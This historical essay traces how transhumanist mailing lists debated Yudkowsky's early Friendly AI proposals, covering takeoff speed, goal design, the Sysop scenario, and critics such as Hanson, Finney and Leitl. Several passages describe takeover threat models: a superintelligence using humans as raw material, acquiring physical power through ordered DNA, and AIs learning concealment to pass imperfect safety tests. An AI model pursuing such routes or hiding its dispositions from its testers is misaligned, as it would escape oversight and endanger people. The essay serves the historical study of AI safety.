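# How transhumanists and AGI developers received the first Friendly AI proposals

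## The mailing lists and the proposal put to them

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an artificial intelligence whose goals lead it to act for the good of humans, and for the study of how to build one. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, was 21 when he published the first full account of the idea in 2001. It concerned machines that can handle the range of problems humans can, which people now call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. That label became common only after the first of these debates. Most of his early readers were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the present limits of human lifespan, body and intellect. They met on two internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, and a few of them were trying to build general AI themselves.

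### The Extropians list and SL4

The Extropians list grew out of a magazine, *Extropy*. Max More, a philosopher with a strong interest in life extension, and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow published the first issue in 1988, in 50 copies. The email list followed in 1991, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). One of the founders recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students with no money started the institute behind the list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a page introducing a searchable copy of the archive, counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. Wikipedia's list of notable members, which the page reproduces, includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology (building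 machines and materials atom by atom).

The members believed that progress had no limit, and most also shared a political outlook. Goertzel, an AI developer who knew several of them, wrote that the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. He was not neutral, since he disliked much of what they stood for, but the Ottawa Citizen (1995) had also listed Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek among the movement's sources, along with cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. More himself was the first person in Europe to sign up with the cryonics company Alcor. These commitments shaped how the list would receive a proposal about AI. Libertarians distrust any single holder of power, and for people who hoped that technology would save them from death, delay meant that more people would die.

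Not everyone in this scene assumed that humans had to survive. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom Goertzel describes as an Extropian hero, told an interviewer in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

Yudkowsky's subject was the Singularity, which in these debates means the point at which smarter-than-human minds exist and begin to shape the future. In 1998 he published the first version of a design sketch, "Coding a Transhuman AI", and during that year and the next, members of the Extropians list argued about what such a mind would do with the people around it. At the time he mainly wanted the Singularity to come soon, a view he later revised. In April 1999 he announced a smaller list for people who wanted to bring it about. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky 1999) praises the Extropians for their brilliance and repeats the complaint that nobody there discussed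 what to do now or had the money to do it. The new list was to be strictly practical. Its rules excluded ethics, philosophy and the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle, and referred anyone who wanted to discuss them back to the Extropians.

SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", had a wider scope. Its first message was sent on 6 February 2000. A participant recalls in *my recollection of how this all got started* that Yudkowsky thought most people could not think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already knew, so he started a list for the most shocking ideas, chiefly AGI. Members discussed the Singularity and Friendly AI in most detail on SL4, while proposals still reached the broader transhumanist public through the Extropians list.

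### The Singularity Institute and its book

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky sent the Extropians and the Singularitarians a strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He argued that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and that AI was the best way to get past the danger, so AI had to come first. He set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and stated explicitly that these were deadlines for winning the race, not forecasts. The plan called for an open-source AI industry and a non-profit organization to support it.

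On 27 July 2000, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky founded the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013. Its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the Timelines website's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky soon marked much of the older plan as obsolete. The institute now intended to have a private research team design the AI, which made it considerably more important what that team would put into it.

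Yudkowsky had meant to answer that question in a short companion paper to "Coding a Transhuman AI", and in September 2000 he took what he expected to be a brief break from that work to write it. When *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced the companion on 18 April 2001, it had reached 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the parent work. This was an "open commentary" draft for the academic and futurist communities. Yudkowsky asked readers to check the list of frequent questions before sending objections, since the institute had already heard quite a few.

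Version 1.0, now a separate work titled *Creating Friendly AI*, appeared on 15 June 2001 and was 909 kilobytes long. It came with the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI", the institute's recommendations to anyone developing such a system. The book's version history dates both to 15 June, but Timelines dates the guidelines to the day before. The first page carries praise from Drexler and from Goertzel, by then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, who called the book "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

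### What readers had to accept

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines an AI as Friendly if it benefits humans and does not harm them once it can make plans in the real world, however much further it advances. The case for working on this in 2001 rests on four claims.

1. A mind's goals depend on its design. Humans are selfish and tend to abuse power because evolution made them so, and an AI need not share either trait. Benevolence does not come free either. The book's glossary counts any AI built without Friendly AI principles as unFriendly.
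2. A seed AI may improve very fast. A seed AI is one built to understand and improve its own design, over and over, so that each gain helps with the next. It can also add hardware, and transistors switch far faster than neurons fire. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability so fast that nobody can intervene; he wrote of weeks or hours. In a slow or soft takeoff the same rise would take months or years.
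3. The first such mind may settle what follows. It would have, at least in potential, nearly absolute physical power. One route he sketched runs through biology: a mind that could work out how proteins fold could order custom DNA from existing commercial laboratories and have nanotechnology as soon as the orders came back.
4. So its builders must work out its goals beforehand. They cannot count on pulling the plug, and any safeguard that depends on the AI being dim or misinformed will fail as it grows.

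A skeptic would dispute the speed of takeoff first, but Yudkowsky had a reply that did not depend on agreement about it. The engineer of a toll bridge should plan for ten times the expected traffic, while the accountant should plan for half of it. Likewise, he argued, someone designing an AI's goals should assume a fast takeoff and a powerful AI. By his rough calculation, a 0.1% chance of a transhuman AI, with billions of lives at stake, matters as much as the certainty of an AI that runs a city's traffic, though he did not claim to follow such arithmetic strictly.

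This is a good argument for preparing, but it does less to show that preparation is possible. Yudkowsky conceded that the problem has no solution under severe enough engineering assumptions. The need for forethought also depends heavily on a fast takeoff. If takeoff were soft, people could watch an AI go wrong and correct it, so they would have much less need to get everything right the first time.

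He also argued for starting early because more computing power makes AI easier to build, by letting brute force substitute for insight, but does not obviously make Friendliness easier, which depends on architecture and understanding. As hardware improves, the skill needed to build an AI falls toward and eventually below the skill needed to build a safe one, so waiting makes things worse. He dismissed relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of research on a dangerous technology. He thought society could choose between changes but could not stop or go back.

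Yudkowsky thought it nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, including philosophical ones. Instead of working out the goals as a list of prohibitions, he therefore put most of his effort into an AI that would want to learn what Friendliness is and want its programmers to correct it. He told a journalist, "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do".

The technical core of the proposal is the supergoal, a goal that an AI holds for its own sake and from which it derives its lesser goals, or subgoals. Someone driving to work, for example, opens the car door to get in, gets in to drive to the office, and goes to the office to do her job. Opening the door has no value of its own, so if she loses her keys she can take the train without losing anything she cares about. This chain of goals should end in something she wants for its own sake, which is her supergoal.

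Yudkowsky expressed the idea in simple arithmetic. If reaching goal A is worth 14.81 units more than missing it, and event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E's desirability is 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the value of A falls to 10.06, the value of E automatically falls to 8.35.

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the top-level goal. Even self-improvement is a subgoal, which the AI pursues only because it predicts that a better version of itself will do more good. An AI that believes its changes to itself may go wrong without outside guidance therefore has a reason to stop and call its programmers. For systems too primitive to hold such a belief, Yudkowsky proposed a mechanical substitute, a counter that halts self-improvement if, say, 50,000 improvements occur in a day when 1,000 is normal. He called the counter makeshift but recommended it for every self-improving program.

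### The Sysop Scenario

In the book, Yudkowsky speculated that a Friendly superintelligence might choose to become a "Sysop", named after the system operator who manages a shared computer. This idea attracted more attention than its role in the design warranted. The Sysop would control all matter in human space at the lowest level and block acts of aggression, much as an operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory. Killing someone without their consent would become as impossible as breaking a law of physics, but people could otherwise do as they liked. Everyone alive might receive an equal share of the Solar System and an offer of uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, where it could run faster and be modified. Anyone who preferred to stay on Earth as an ordinary human could do so.

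His reason was that the alternatives looked unstable. If many superintelligences each ran a territory, one would eventually turn out to be an aggressor and take over the undefended territories. And if defenses were perfect, a cruel ruler could torture the inhabitants of a sealed territory forever, because nobody could reach them.

Yudkowsky labeled all this as personal opinion. The AI would adopt the Sysop as a subgoal only if it predicted good results, and the programmers would neither write it in nor decide whether it was a good idea. He granted that if someone showed that neither danger was real, he would no longer have grounds to expect a Sysop. The disclaimer is clear, but it was unlikely to satisfy libertarian readers. He did think the outcome probable, and he used it in the book as an extreme case to show how much might one day depend on getting Friendliness right.

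### The press in April 2001

Wired published *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) within a day of the draft's release. The article described Yudkowsky, the draft's author, as a 21-year-old with no schooling past childhood who believed the Singularity might arrive as early as the next day. It summarized his argument briefly, saying that a sufficiently smart computer might decide it had no use for people and that the remedy was to build friendliness in. It also quoted what sounds like an older view of Yudkowsky's, that his "first allegiance" was to the Singularity and not to humanity. This probably confused readers, since the article was about keeping humans safe.

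The academics McCullagh consulted were unimpressed. One well-known researcher, whom he did not name, replied, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, gave a reason. He thought making a system reasonably intelligent was such an enormous challenge that making it friendly would be relatively easy. Halevy was directly denying that the problem needed early work, though two replies can't show what the whole field thought.

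Other outlets mostly passed on the institute's own words. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, ran a notice credited to Yudkowsky, one of its senior associates, that the draft was open for comment. On 3 May the site KurzweilAI.net published *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for beginners.

Eugen Leitl, a list member, forwarded the Wired article to the Extropians on the morning it appeared and sided with the anonymous researcher. "Nothing convinces better than a killer demo," he told Yudkowsky. Adrian Tymes (2001), replying in the same thread, agreed and mentioned that he had once offered to program part of the plan himself. In a passage quoted by another subscriber, Arctic Fox (2001), Tymes also urged Yudkowsky to publish every detail he had while the publicity lasted. Tymes thought there was at best a single-digit percent chance that this would decide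 between an early Friendly AI and a late unFriendly one, but he considered that enough to act on.

Yudkowsky's answer to the article reached the list on 20 April, again through Leitl. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) complained that McCullagh had written too much about him and nothing specific about his proposal. He thought a single mention of probabilistic supergoals might have made a cognitive scientist curious. He said that the institute had no running code, had always said so, and was begging for the money to start writing some. He asked how anyone would judge it worth funding if it did nothing in the meantime.

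## The view that careful goal design was unnecessary or premature

Members of the Extropians list had been arguing over a view close to Alon Halevy's, that friendliness would be the easy part, since 5 September 2000, when a subscriber who wrote as Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly to humans at all. Several people who replied thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would be friendly without anyone designing it to be. Others thought that autumn that such machines were too distant or too doubtful to plan for, and one of them held that view for decades.

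### Intelligence as a source of good will

J. R. Molloy (2000) gave the shortest version of this view on 24 September in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, writing that AIs "will want to be friendly because it's the intelligent way to go". He linked to a paper but gave no argument. Earlier that day he had written that he expected AI to befriend "those who befriend intelligence" and to deal with the rest by "sterilizing" them, and that he looked forward to AI ridding the world of politics and religion. On 28 September he supposed that AIs would be very friendly toward each other and "perhaps" toward people.

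Some of this was surely provocation, but it shows that Molloy was not using "friendly" as Yudkowsky did. An AI that was kind only to those it judged intelligent could fit Molloy's description and still kill most of humanity. Molloy remarked at the end of the month that everyone had their own idea of what "friendly" meant.

Other members gave reasons to expect an AI to be friendly. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted in reply, Michael Lorrey expected an AI to grasp quickly that it owed its existence to its makers and still needed their help to become independent. Samantha Atkins thought an intelligence that linked human minds together would be more likely to understand people and empathize with them. Jon Reeves asked why an AI would want to be *un*friendly. He argued that exterminating or enslaving several billion people would take a great deal of time and energy, and he believed that most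 intelligent beings valued diversity.

Yudkowsky answered Reeves on 7 September, and his answer also addresses most of the other objections. He agreed that a superintelligence would have no motive to exterminate anyone, but he worried that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter and "will use us for spare parts". Valuing diversity is a goal, and he asked how that goal would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". If Reeves replied that diversity makes the universe a better place, then wanting a better universe would be a further goal whose origin also needed explaining. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the programmers would put Friendliness into the AI.

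Yudkowsky used the same argument against pessimists. Zero Powers had imagined himself in the AI's position and concluded that he would resent spending his time on the "puny, little problems" of lesser minds. Yudkowsky replied that this resentment was a human trait, which had evolved because it helped our ancestors avoid exploitation. Zero Powers then objected that an AI content to grant wishes would have no curiosity, and that nobody could build a superintelligence without curiosity. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could seek knowledge as a subgoal, because knowledge would help it grant wishes, and that it would not need to take pleasure in discovery.

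An agent's abilities do not necessarily determine its goals. Philosophers now call a version of this idea the orthogonality thesis. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a later paper that defends it, argues that if humans can build human-level AIs at all, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for superintelligent AIs. An agent therefore cannot be presumed moral just because it is very intelligent. Eugen Leitl had made the point more simply on the list, arguing that humans are intelligent and are also the planet's biggest predators.

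The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how often a given way of building them would produce good ones. Someone could accept it and still expect decent programmers, working from human materials, to usually build a decent machine. Molloy's claim was stronger because it required intelligence alone to make a machine decent.

J. Storrs Hall later gave a proper argument for that stronger claim in a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*. According to a summary of the chapter, Hall holds that humans have become better because they have become smarter, so AIs free of our animal heritage should go further and develop a "hyperhuman morality". He may well be right about humans. But greater intelligence in humans refines sympathies they already have, which are also part of that heritage, so a machine without the heritage might have no sympathies to refine.

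Peter Voss, an entrepreneur trying to build general AI, is said to hold a similar view, that more intelligence brings better morals, but the attribution is second-hand. Danaylov (2014) describes Voss's interest in moral philosophy and an interview with him that covered Ayn Rand and the motivation of AGI. This does not show that he thought careful goal design was unnecessary.

Yudkowsky understood the appeal of the idea because he had once held it. In a December 2004 message, he traced his old belief in "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences partly to his parents and others, who had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about humans, and by his account, defending himself against their mistake led him to assume wrongly that intelligence would make AIs moral.

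In September 2000, Yudkowsky still partly held the old belief. He told Zero Powers that a superintelligence would discard its programmers' suggestions if an objective morality existed, and would have no reason to if none did. The programmers' choice of goals would matter much less if one existed, so his case for careful design depended partly on that unsettled question. In early 2001 he wrote that he had moved his "default assumption" from objective morality to Friendly AI.

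Later skeptics have mostly had to rely on arguments other than the claim that AIs would be good without careful design. When Yudkowsky gave a list of premises to the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted the danger, Caplan (2016) immediately agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of that premise too full of jargon to judge. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe the assumption that intelligent machines will be moral as unspoken but still current.

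### Breeding from the friendliest

Molloy also proposed breeding AIs for friendliness. On 5 September he pointed out that scientists who can make one AI can copy it into millions. They could let the copies compete for the right to reproduce, breed from the friendliest and terminate the rest. He argued that by the time the AIs surpassed humans, many generations of culling would have made them more trustworthy than any person. If one thinks of AI as a population, he wrote, "the problem of making them friendly disappears".

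The approach is attractive because nobody has to understand how a mind works or write down its goals. Leitl replied the next morning that nobody could supervise so many AIs or certify them safe in every situation. An imperfect test would also miss more dangerous AIs as the number tested grew. Suppose, for illustration, that the breeders test a million AIs, that half of them would harm people if they got the chance, and that the test catches 99.9% of those. Five hundred dangerous AIs would pass. Breeding from the survivors would spread whatever traits got them through, including any talent for concealment. Good behavior in AIs weaker than their keepers is also limited evidence of how AIs would behave when their keepers could no longer terminate them.

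On 25 September, Molloy conceded that perhaps he expected evolution to produce a friendly AI because he didn't know enough about coding one, and added, "Who does?" He still relied on culling, since he expected many stages of problem-solving ability to come before a human-level AI, which would give people time to notice a bad prototype and remove it. Leitl had asked earlier what would happen if a seed AI took over the world's networks in only five minutes. Molloy could offer no such assurance for that case, and asked who knew whether exterminating humanity would make AIs happy.

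Later on the 25th, Molloy wondered whether a digital equivalent of the hormones that make parents dote on their children could compel AIs to love their creators. This is a form of goal design. The breeding plan is a cruder form, because somebody has to decide what counts as the friendliest AI and build a test for it. Molloy believed the work would be easy, but he never really argued that it was unnecessary.

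On September 14 Yudkowsky announced that these arguments had convinced him of one thing, that he needed to write a web page specifically about Friendly AI. This was the "short" companion paper that grew into the book. Ten days later he complained that nobody would even distinguish subgoals from supergoals. Samantha Atkins told him that a leader had to learn to motivate and enroll people. Yudkowsky replied that he needed only a few people to understand, and that most of them would on the first try.

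### Kurzweil and the inevitable curve

Goal design would also be pointless if the course of the future were already fixed. Yudkowsky attributed something like this belief to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who did much to popularize the Singularity. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the SL4 list that Kurzweil had responded with "blank incomprehension" whenever Yudkowsky raised the idea of influencing the Singularity.

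Yudkowsky's explanation was that Kurzweil wanted to convince audiences the Singularity would certainly happen. Saying "do this and the outcome will be better" implies that without it the outcome might be worse, or might not come at all. To someone arguing for inevitability, that seems to weaken the case. Yudkowsky reported two remarks in support. In a discussion with Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who gave the Singularity its modern meaning, Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but said that the Singularity would not begin to "tear the fabric of human understanding until 2040". And when Yudkowsky asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology, Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power, to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil saw superintelligence as another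 industrial product, which would arrive on schedule without changing the pace of technological progress.

This account comes from an opponent, and much of it is guesswork about motives. Goertzel, whom Yudkowsky was answering, was sure that Kurzweil explained the Singularity to people partly to nudge it in a better direction, away from public fear and incomprehension. Yudkowsky also thought that Kurzweil's influence was probably a net benefit. Even if Yudkowsky was right about everything else, his message describes Kurzweil only as not taking up the question of goal design, which is a weaker claim than saying he considered it and found it unnecessary.

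### Hal Finney's five premises

Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, made the best short case for caution about the whole chain of reasoning. He was responding to talk of using force to stop AI projects, an idea Leitl had raised. On 2 October, in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Finney (2000) listed the assumptions needed to get from somebody trying to evolve a self-improving AI to the death of most human beings. The process must work at all, the AI must not hit a bottleneck as it improves itself, it must want to wipe out humans, and it must succeed. Finney then added a fifth assumption, that this would be a bad thing.

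Finney's first premise was that people would have to reach nearly human-level AI by their own efforts, a goal that had "thwarted decades of effort". Molloy objected that people had imagined flying machines for centuries, yet sixty years after the feeble airplanes of 1910 they had walked on the Moon. Past failure is poor evidence that something can't be done, but it is better evidence about how soon it will be done, which was mostly what Finney was arguing about.

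He had two doubts about self-improvement. First, a machine of merely human intelligence might not help much, because a person with an IQ of 100 could probably contribute little to an AI project advanced enough to build such a machine. Second, more intelligent brains would be more complex. If complexity grew faster than intelligence, a smarter brain would find it harder to see how to improve itself, and self-improvement would stall.

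The second doubt depends on the ratio of each redesign's gain to the one before it. Suppose an AI starts at level 100 and its first redesign gains it 10 points. If each later redesign yields 80% of the previous gain, the gains add up to 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50, and the AI never gets past 150. If each yields 120% of the previous gain, the AI gains about 260 points in ten rounds and is still accelerating. Finney thought it "very plausible" that the ratio would fall below one. Molloy said this made no sense, because a smarter brain has more capability to see how to improve itself. That is true, but it ignores Finney's other point, that a smarter brain is also harder to understand. Neither had a measurement of the ratio.

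Finney called the third premise "a leap", arguing that an evolved AI might turn out friendly in Yudkowsky's sense or might find humans useful as tools. But the premise as Finney worded it is stronger than the danger requires. Yudkowsky had said in September that a superintelligence could destroy people without wanting them gone, if it had a use for the matter they were made of. The premise should be that the AI has goals whose pursuit would kill us, which is considerably easier to satisfy.

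Finney also questioned whether the AI would succeed, noting that it would start with physical handicaps and that intelligence had often not been decisive in history and evolution. "Super-intelligence is not omnipotence," he wrote. Molloy agreed with him on this point, and said that Stephen Hawking was only as menacing as his electric wheelchair could make him. The comparison is weak because Hawking could not copy himself or speed up his own thinking, as an AI might, and even he could ask other people to act for him. Yudkowsky tried to show, with his route through mail-order DNA, how an AI without a body might gain the means to act physically, although in 2000 nobody could say how well it would work.

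Finney's remark on the fifth premise drew the sharpest response. He distinguished between mindless self-copying machines that consumed humanity and an "expanding, curious, exploratory new super-intelligent life form" that replaced it. He pointed out that people justify destroying less advanced life for the sake of more advanced life every time they eat. He suggested that, from a distant enough perspective, replacement by a more aware and more conscious intelligence "may not be entirely evil", though he did not say that it should happen.

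Samantha Atkins replied the same day that humans were already an expanding, curious and exploratory life form, and that ending humanity, as opposed to transforming it, was "as bad as it gets". She also asked which framework of values let Finney step outside humanity altogether, since people can only judge an outcome from within some framework. This question is strong but perhaps not decisive, because a human being can care about awareness and curiosity wherever they occur, and so prefer a successor that has them to one that doesn't. It doesn't follow that the successor is worth the lives of everyone now alive. Finney's distinction also gives some support to working on goals, since whether an AI's descendants are curious and conscious or mindless presumably depends on how somebody built that AI.

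### What the premises add up to

Finney did not assign probabilities to his assumptions, but modest differences in confidence about each one compound. If each of the four factual premises has a probability of 0.5, the chance that all four hold is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 0.8 each, it is about 41%, almost seven times as high. This is one reason why reasonable people on the mailing list could differ so widely.

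Simple multiplication also assumes that the premises are independent, and they are not. An AI that meets no bottleneck is much more capable than one that stalls slightly above human level, so it is more likely to succeed in whatever it attempts. If the first three premises stay at 0.5 but the probability of success given those three is 0.9, the total rises from 6% to about 11%. The probabilities of the first two premises also depend on whether they refer to one project or to all projects together. Someone might think a particular team in 2000 was very unlikely to build a self-improving AI and still think it likely that some team eventually would.

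Whether a 6% risk is small enough to ignore depends on the proposed response. Finney concluded that "you have to be awfully sure of yourself" to take final, violent action against a threat with so many uncertainties, and a probability of 6% or even 41% supports him. Research on an AI's goals is a much less drastic response and has no victims. With about six billion people alive in 2000, a 6% chance of losing them all means about 375 million expected deaths, and even Yudkowsky's figure of 0.1% means six million. These figures are products of guesses, and they don't show that the research would help. But the research acts directly on one of Finney's premises. If it cut the chance that the AI's goals are lethal from 0.5 to 0.1, the total in the first illustration would fall from about 6% to just over 1%.

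Finney might well have accepted some of this. In September he had written, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted and agreed with, that people would have to direct an AI in its early phases and that the idea of a system choosing its own goals seemed contradictory. He doubted the speed and certainty of the disaster more than the need for somebody to supply the goals.

Finney addressed timing in a second message on 2 October, which Brian Atkins answered point by point that night. Atkins had given "the next 20 years (max)" as the period that mattered. Finney thought superhuman AI could easily take longer, because the growth in computer speed might level off, software had always improved slowly, and AI researchers had a record of over-optimism. He expected progress toward human equivalence to be slow and frustrating. Companies would use each improvement at once, he predicted, so the public would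 be discussing the ethical problems long before a superhuman AI could appear, and might even demand restrictions on research.

Brian Atkins did not really dispute the timetable. He said nobody had anything to worry about if it was right, but asked what people would do if it was wrong. He laughed at the idea that the public would be well aware of the state of the art, and doubted that any government would outlaw a kind of software that already had a huge market. Finney was right about the twenty years, which ended in 2020 without a superhuman AI. His further inference that a slow approach would leave society well prepared is a separate claim, since people can see a problem coming for years without solving it.

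### A windshield for a horse and buggy

Finney was a sympathetic outsider to AI research. In 2000, members of the list could mostly only guess what professionals would say. On 24 October, in a thread about raising money for the Extropy Institute, Brian Atkins claimed that at least some AI researchers were "getting more awake" to the problem. The Australian science fiction writer Damien Broderick doubted that the idea would appeal to mainstream researchers. He thought they would find it premature, like fitting a horse and buggy with a windshield that could withstand breaking the sound barrier. Broderick added that this was not his own view.

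Yudkowsky replied the next day by recalling an old objection to the idea of runaway nanotechnology, which compared it to a car going wild and learning to live on tree sap. When he first heard the objection, he thought he would start worrying the day cars learned to reproduce. He then wrote, "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy...", and left the sentence unfinished.

The joke contains a serious reply. Engineers make ordinary vehicles faster in steps, so they have time to strengthen the windshield at each one, but a machine that redesigns itself might pass through the intermediate speeds before anybody could react. This reply works only if self-improvement is that fast, which was the point in dispute. A researcher who thought careful goal design was premature would presumably also reject the premise of a self-improving machine.

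Broderick's guess fits what Halevy and the anonymous researcher told Wired six months later. It fits Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, less well. Minsky had heard Yudkowsky speak on Friendly AI at a Foresight Institute gathering. According to Yudkowsky, Minsky worried that an AI told to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, a famous unproved statement about prime numbers, might kill everyone to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky was unimpressed and had "written him off". In his design, solving the conjecture would be a subgoal that served human good, so killing people to achieve it would defeat its purpose. But Minsky's example describes quite accurately what could go wrong with an AI whose designers had not arranged its goals that way, and Yudkowsky seems to have given up on him too quickly.

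### Robin Hanson's demand for an argument

The economist Hanson had been questioning the weakest part of the case since 1998, asking why anyone should expect one machine to improve itself explosively. In an exchange that Yudkowsky answered on 8 September of that year, Hanson pointed out that humans had been improving their own intelligence for a very long time, if intelligence includes everything a modern person knows and can do.

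- Smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they try the easy big ones first, so what remains is harder.
- Growth is social. The whole world economy improves together, and no creature does it alone.
- Easy big wins are very rare. Most growth comes from the accumulation of many small improvements, and Hanson thought that experience with writing AI programs taught the same thing.

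Why, then, should an isolated seed AI find a long stream of easy big wins in its own design?

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He said that evolution optimizes people, and that even if people took control of their own genetics, two separate things would be shaping each other. A seed AI would optimize itself, which he said has no precedent in nature. He expected sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks, because each increment of intelligence either is enough to produce the next one or isn't. In the earlier illustration, the ratio would stay at exactly one only by coincidence. He also claimed that history was less smooth than Hanson supposed. The rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, had been very sudden, and the history of AI consisted of "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures".

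This argument is partly persuasive, because a process that feeds on its own output can behave quite differently from one that doesn't, and extrapolating from the second kind may mislead. But Yudkowsky conceded that he was "just guessing" where the first bottleneck would lie, and he said his confidence came from having designed the system and thought about how it would work, though he had not built it. He also expected a long period of adding computers and fiddling with the code before the breakthrough, so even on his account, slow progress would precede the explosion.

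Ten days later, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, asked why, if so many experts agreed with Yudkowsky, he could find no coherent analysis in favor of explosive growth that had passed editorial review. He also wanted the claim put into measurable terms. Yudkowsky had predicted a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. Hanson replied that the phrase had no clear meaning, since machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income it could earn from solving real problems, and timing by rates of economic growth. He said that anyone who disliked those measures should propose others, and should define "rapidly" and "self-sustaining", because until then there was nothing to argue against.

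Yudkowsky argued in that exchange that the valid reasons were accessible "only through technical knowledge". This was a poor answer to Hanson, who had technical training and said he could follow any reasons Yudkowsky might offer. At the time, Yudkowsky objected to any suggestion that he was alone in his cause, and he named Moravec and Drexler among his allies. By September 2000, he remembered being "alone defending that argument against the legions of Hansonians".

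In June 2006 Yudkowsky sent the list a draft chapter on AI and global risk, which he called the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. Hanson (2006), in *Two draft papers*, praised its companion chapter on cognitive biases as excellent but said he was still stuck in the same place on the AI chapter. He objected that it warned readers not to trust their intuitions about an AI's goals, yet seemed to rely almost entirely on Yudkowsky's own intuitions in concluding that a single, relatively isolated AI could go from negligible to overwhelmingly powerful. The only real argument Hanson found was that an AI could rewrite its code from scratch, while humans have never rewritten the human brain. He saw the code as just one part of the larger system that would let an AI improve, as genes are one modifiable part of natural selection.

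This time he offered his own theory, that growth takes place in the largest system whose members can share improvements. Genes spread within a species, so the species improves far more than any family in it. People share ideas through language, copying and trade, so a small group gains much more from the rest of the world than it invents for itself. He asked why a single AI's improvements wouldn't spread to other AIs and to humans in the same way. For one AI to pull ahead of everybody, it would need both a far more effective way of producing knowledge and a way to share that knowledge internally vastly more easily than with outsiders. A modest advantage would not be enough, because a person already shares ideas within her own head much more easily than with other people, and most innovation still comes from ideas that pass between people.

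This is the most serious objection about timing, because it bears on what goal design is for. If improvements spread through the whole economy, no single AI's goals would settle the future, and people could correct mistakes as they appeared. However, the theory only describes what happens when knowledge can spread, and an AI or its owners might have strong reasons to keep an important advance secret. Hanson accepted that isolated self-improvement was logically possible but saw no reason to think it likely. He and Yudkowsky resumed the argument at much greater length in 2008, in a series of blog posts that later became a book. Hanson's posts included "Shared AI Wins" and "What Core Argument?"

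By 2019 he was explicitly advising people to wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but that it was probably still too early. People would know more later, and saving resources now would leave them more to use then. He added that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. He also worried that years of public alarm would teach people to see the concern as fearmongering and take it less seriously once it became acute.

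Hanson gave the example of a group of people in the year 1000 whose rulers assign them to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that they could not do anything useful and that it would be silly for them to begin by building an academic field. The comparison depends on how far away human-level AI is. Hanson then thought it was at least a century away and perhaps several, an estimate he gave before the large language models of the 2020s. He also said that one should build a field just before one needs it, so if human-level AI is a few decades away or less, a field that takes a few decades to build has to start more or less at once.

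He also did not think a small probability was enough to dismiss the matter. If AI arrived all at once, at an unpredictable moment, and the average wait was two centuries, then the chance of its arriving next year would be one in 200. "Half-a-percent is pretty high, I guess we better do something," he said. He found Yudkowsky's case for early work "perfectly plausible" in that scenario, but he doubted the scenario itself. He took citations to academic papers, the performance of locomotives since about 1800 and the record of computer science as evidence that innovation consists mostly of many small steps with a few larger ones. He therefore expected AI to give plenty of warning before it became dangerous.

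## Eugen Leitl's case that a runaway AI cannot be kept friendly

Eugen Leitl, whose early messages spell his name Eugene, thought a single AI could run away from the rest of the world, which Hanson doubted, and argued that nobody could keep such an AI friendly. He was Yudkowsky's most persistent technical critic on the Extropians list. He made his case in September 2000, apologizing for repeating "these old beaten-up arguments", and was still making it in June 2002.

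Leitl sometimes lost patience. On 25 September 2000 he quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky had likened himself and an ally to physicists stranded among alchemists. Leitl complained that technical criticism kept getting remarks about people's mental powers in reply. He told Yudkowsky to disappear for a few months and come back with something solid. He also said that he would stop commenting on the thread, but he returned two days later.

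Unlike most people in that argument, though, Leitl stated his assumptions. On 29 September he named two premises, that computation has physical limits and that evolution persists, by which he meant that things reproduce imperfectly and compete for limited resources.

### What people could offer

Leitl treated friendliness as a strategy. In his message of 6 September, he wrote that cooperation emerges among agents that interact repeatedly, can recognize each other from past interactions, and measurably profit from them.

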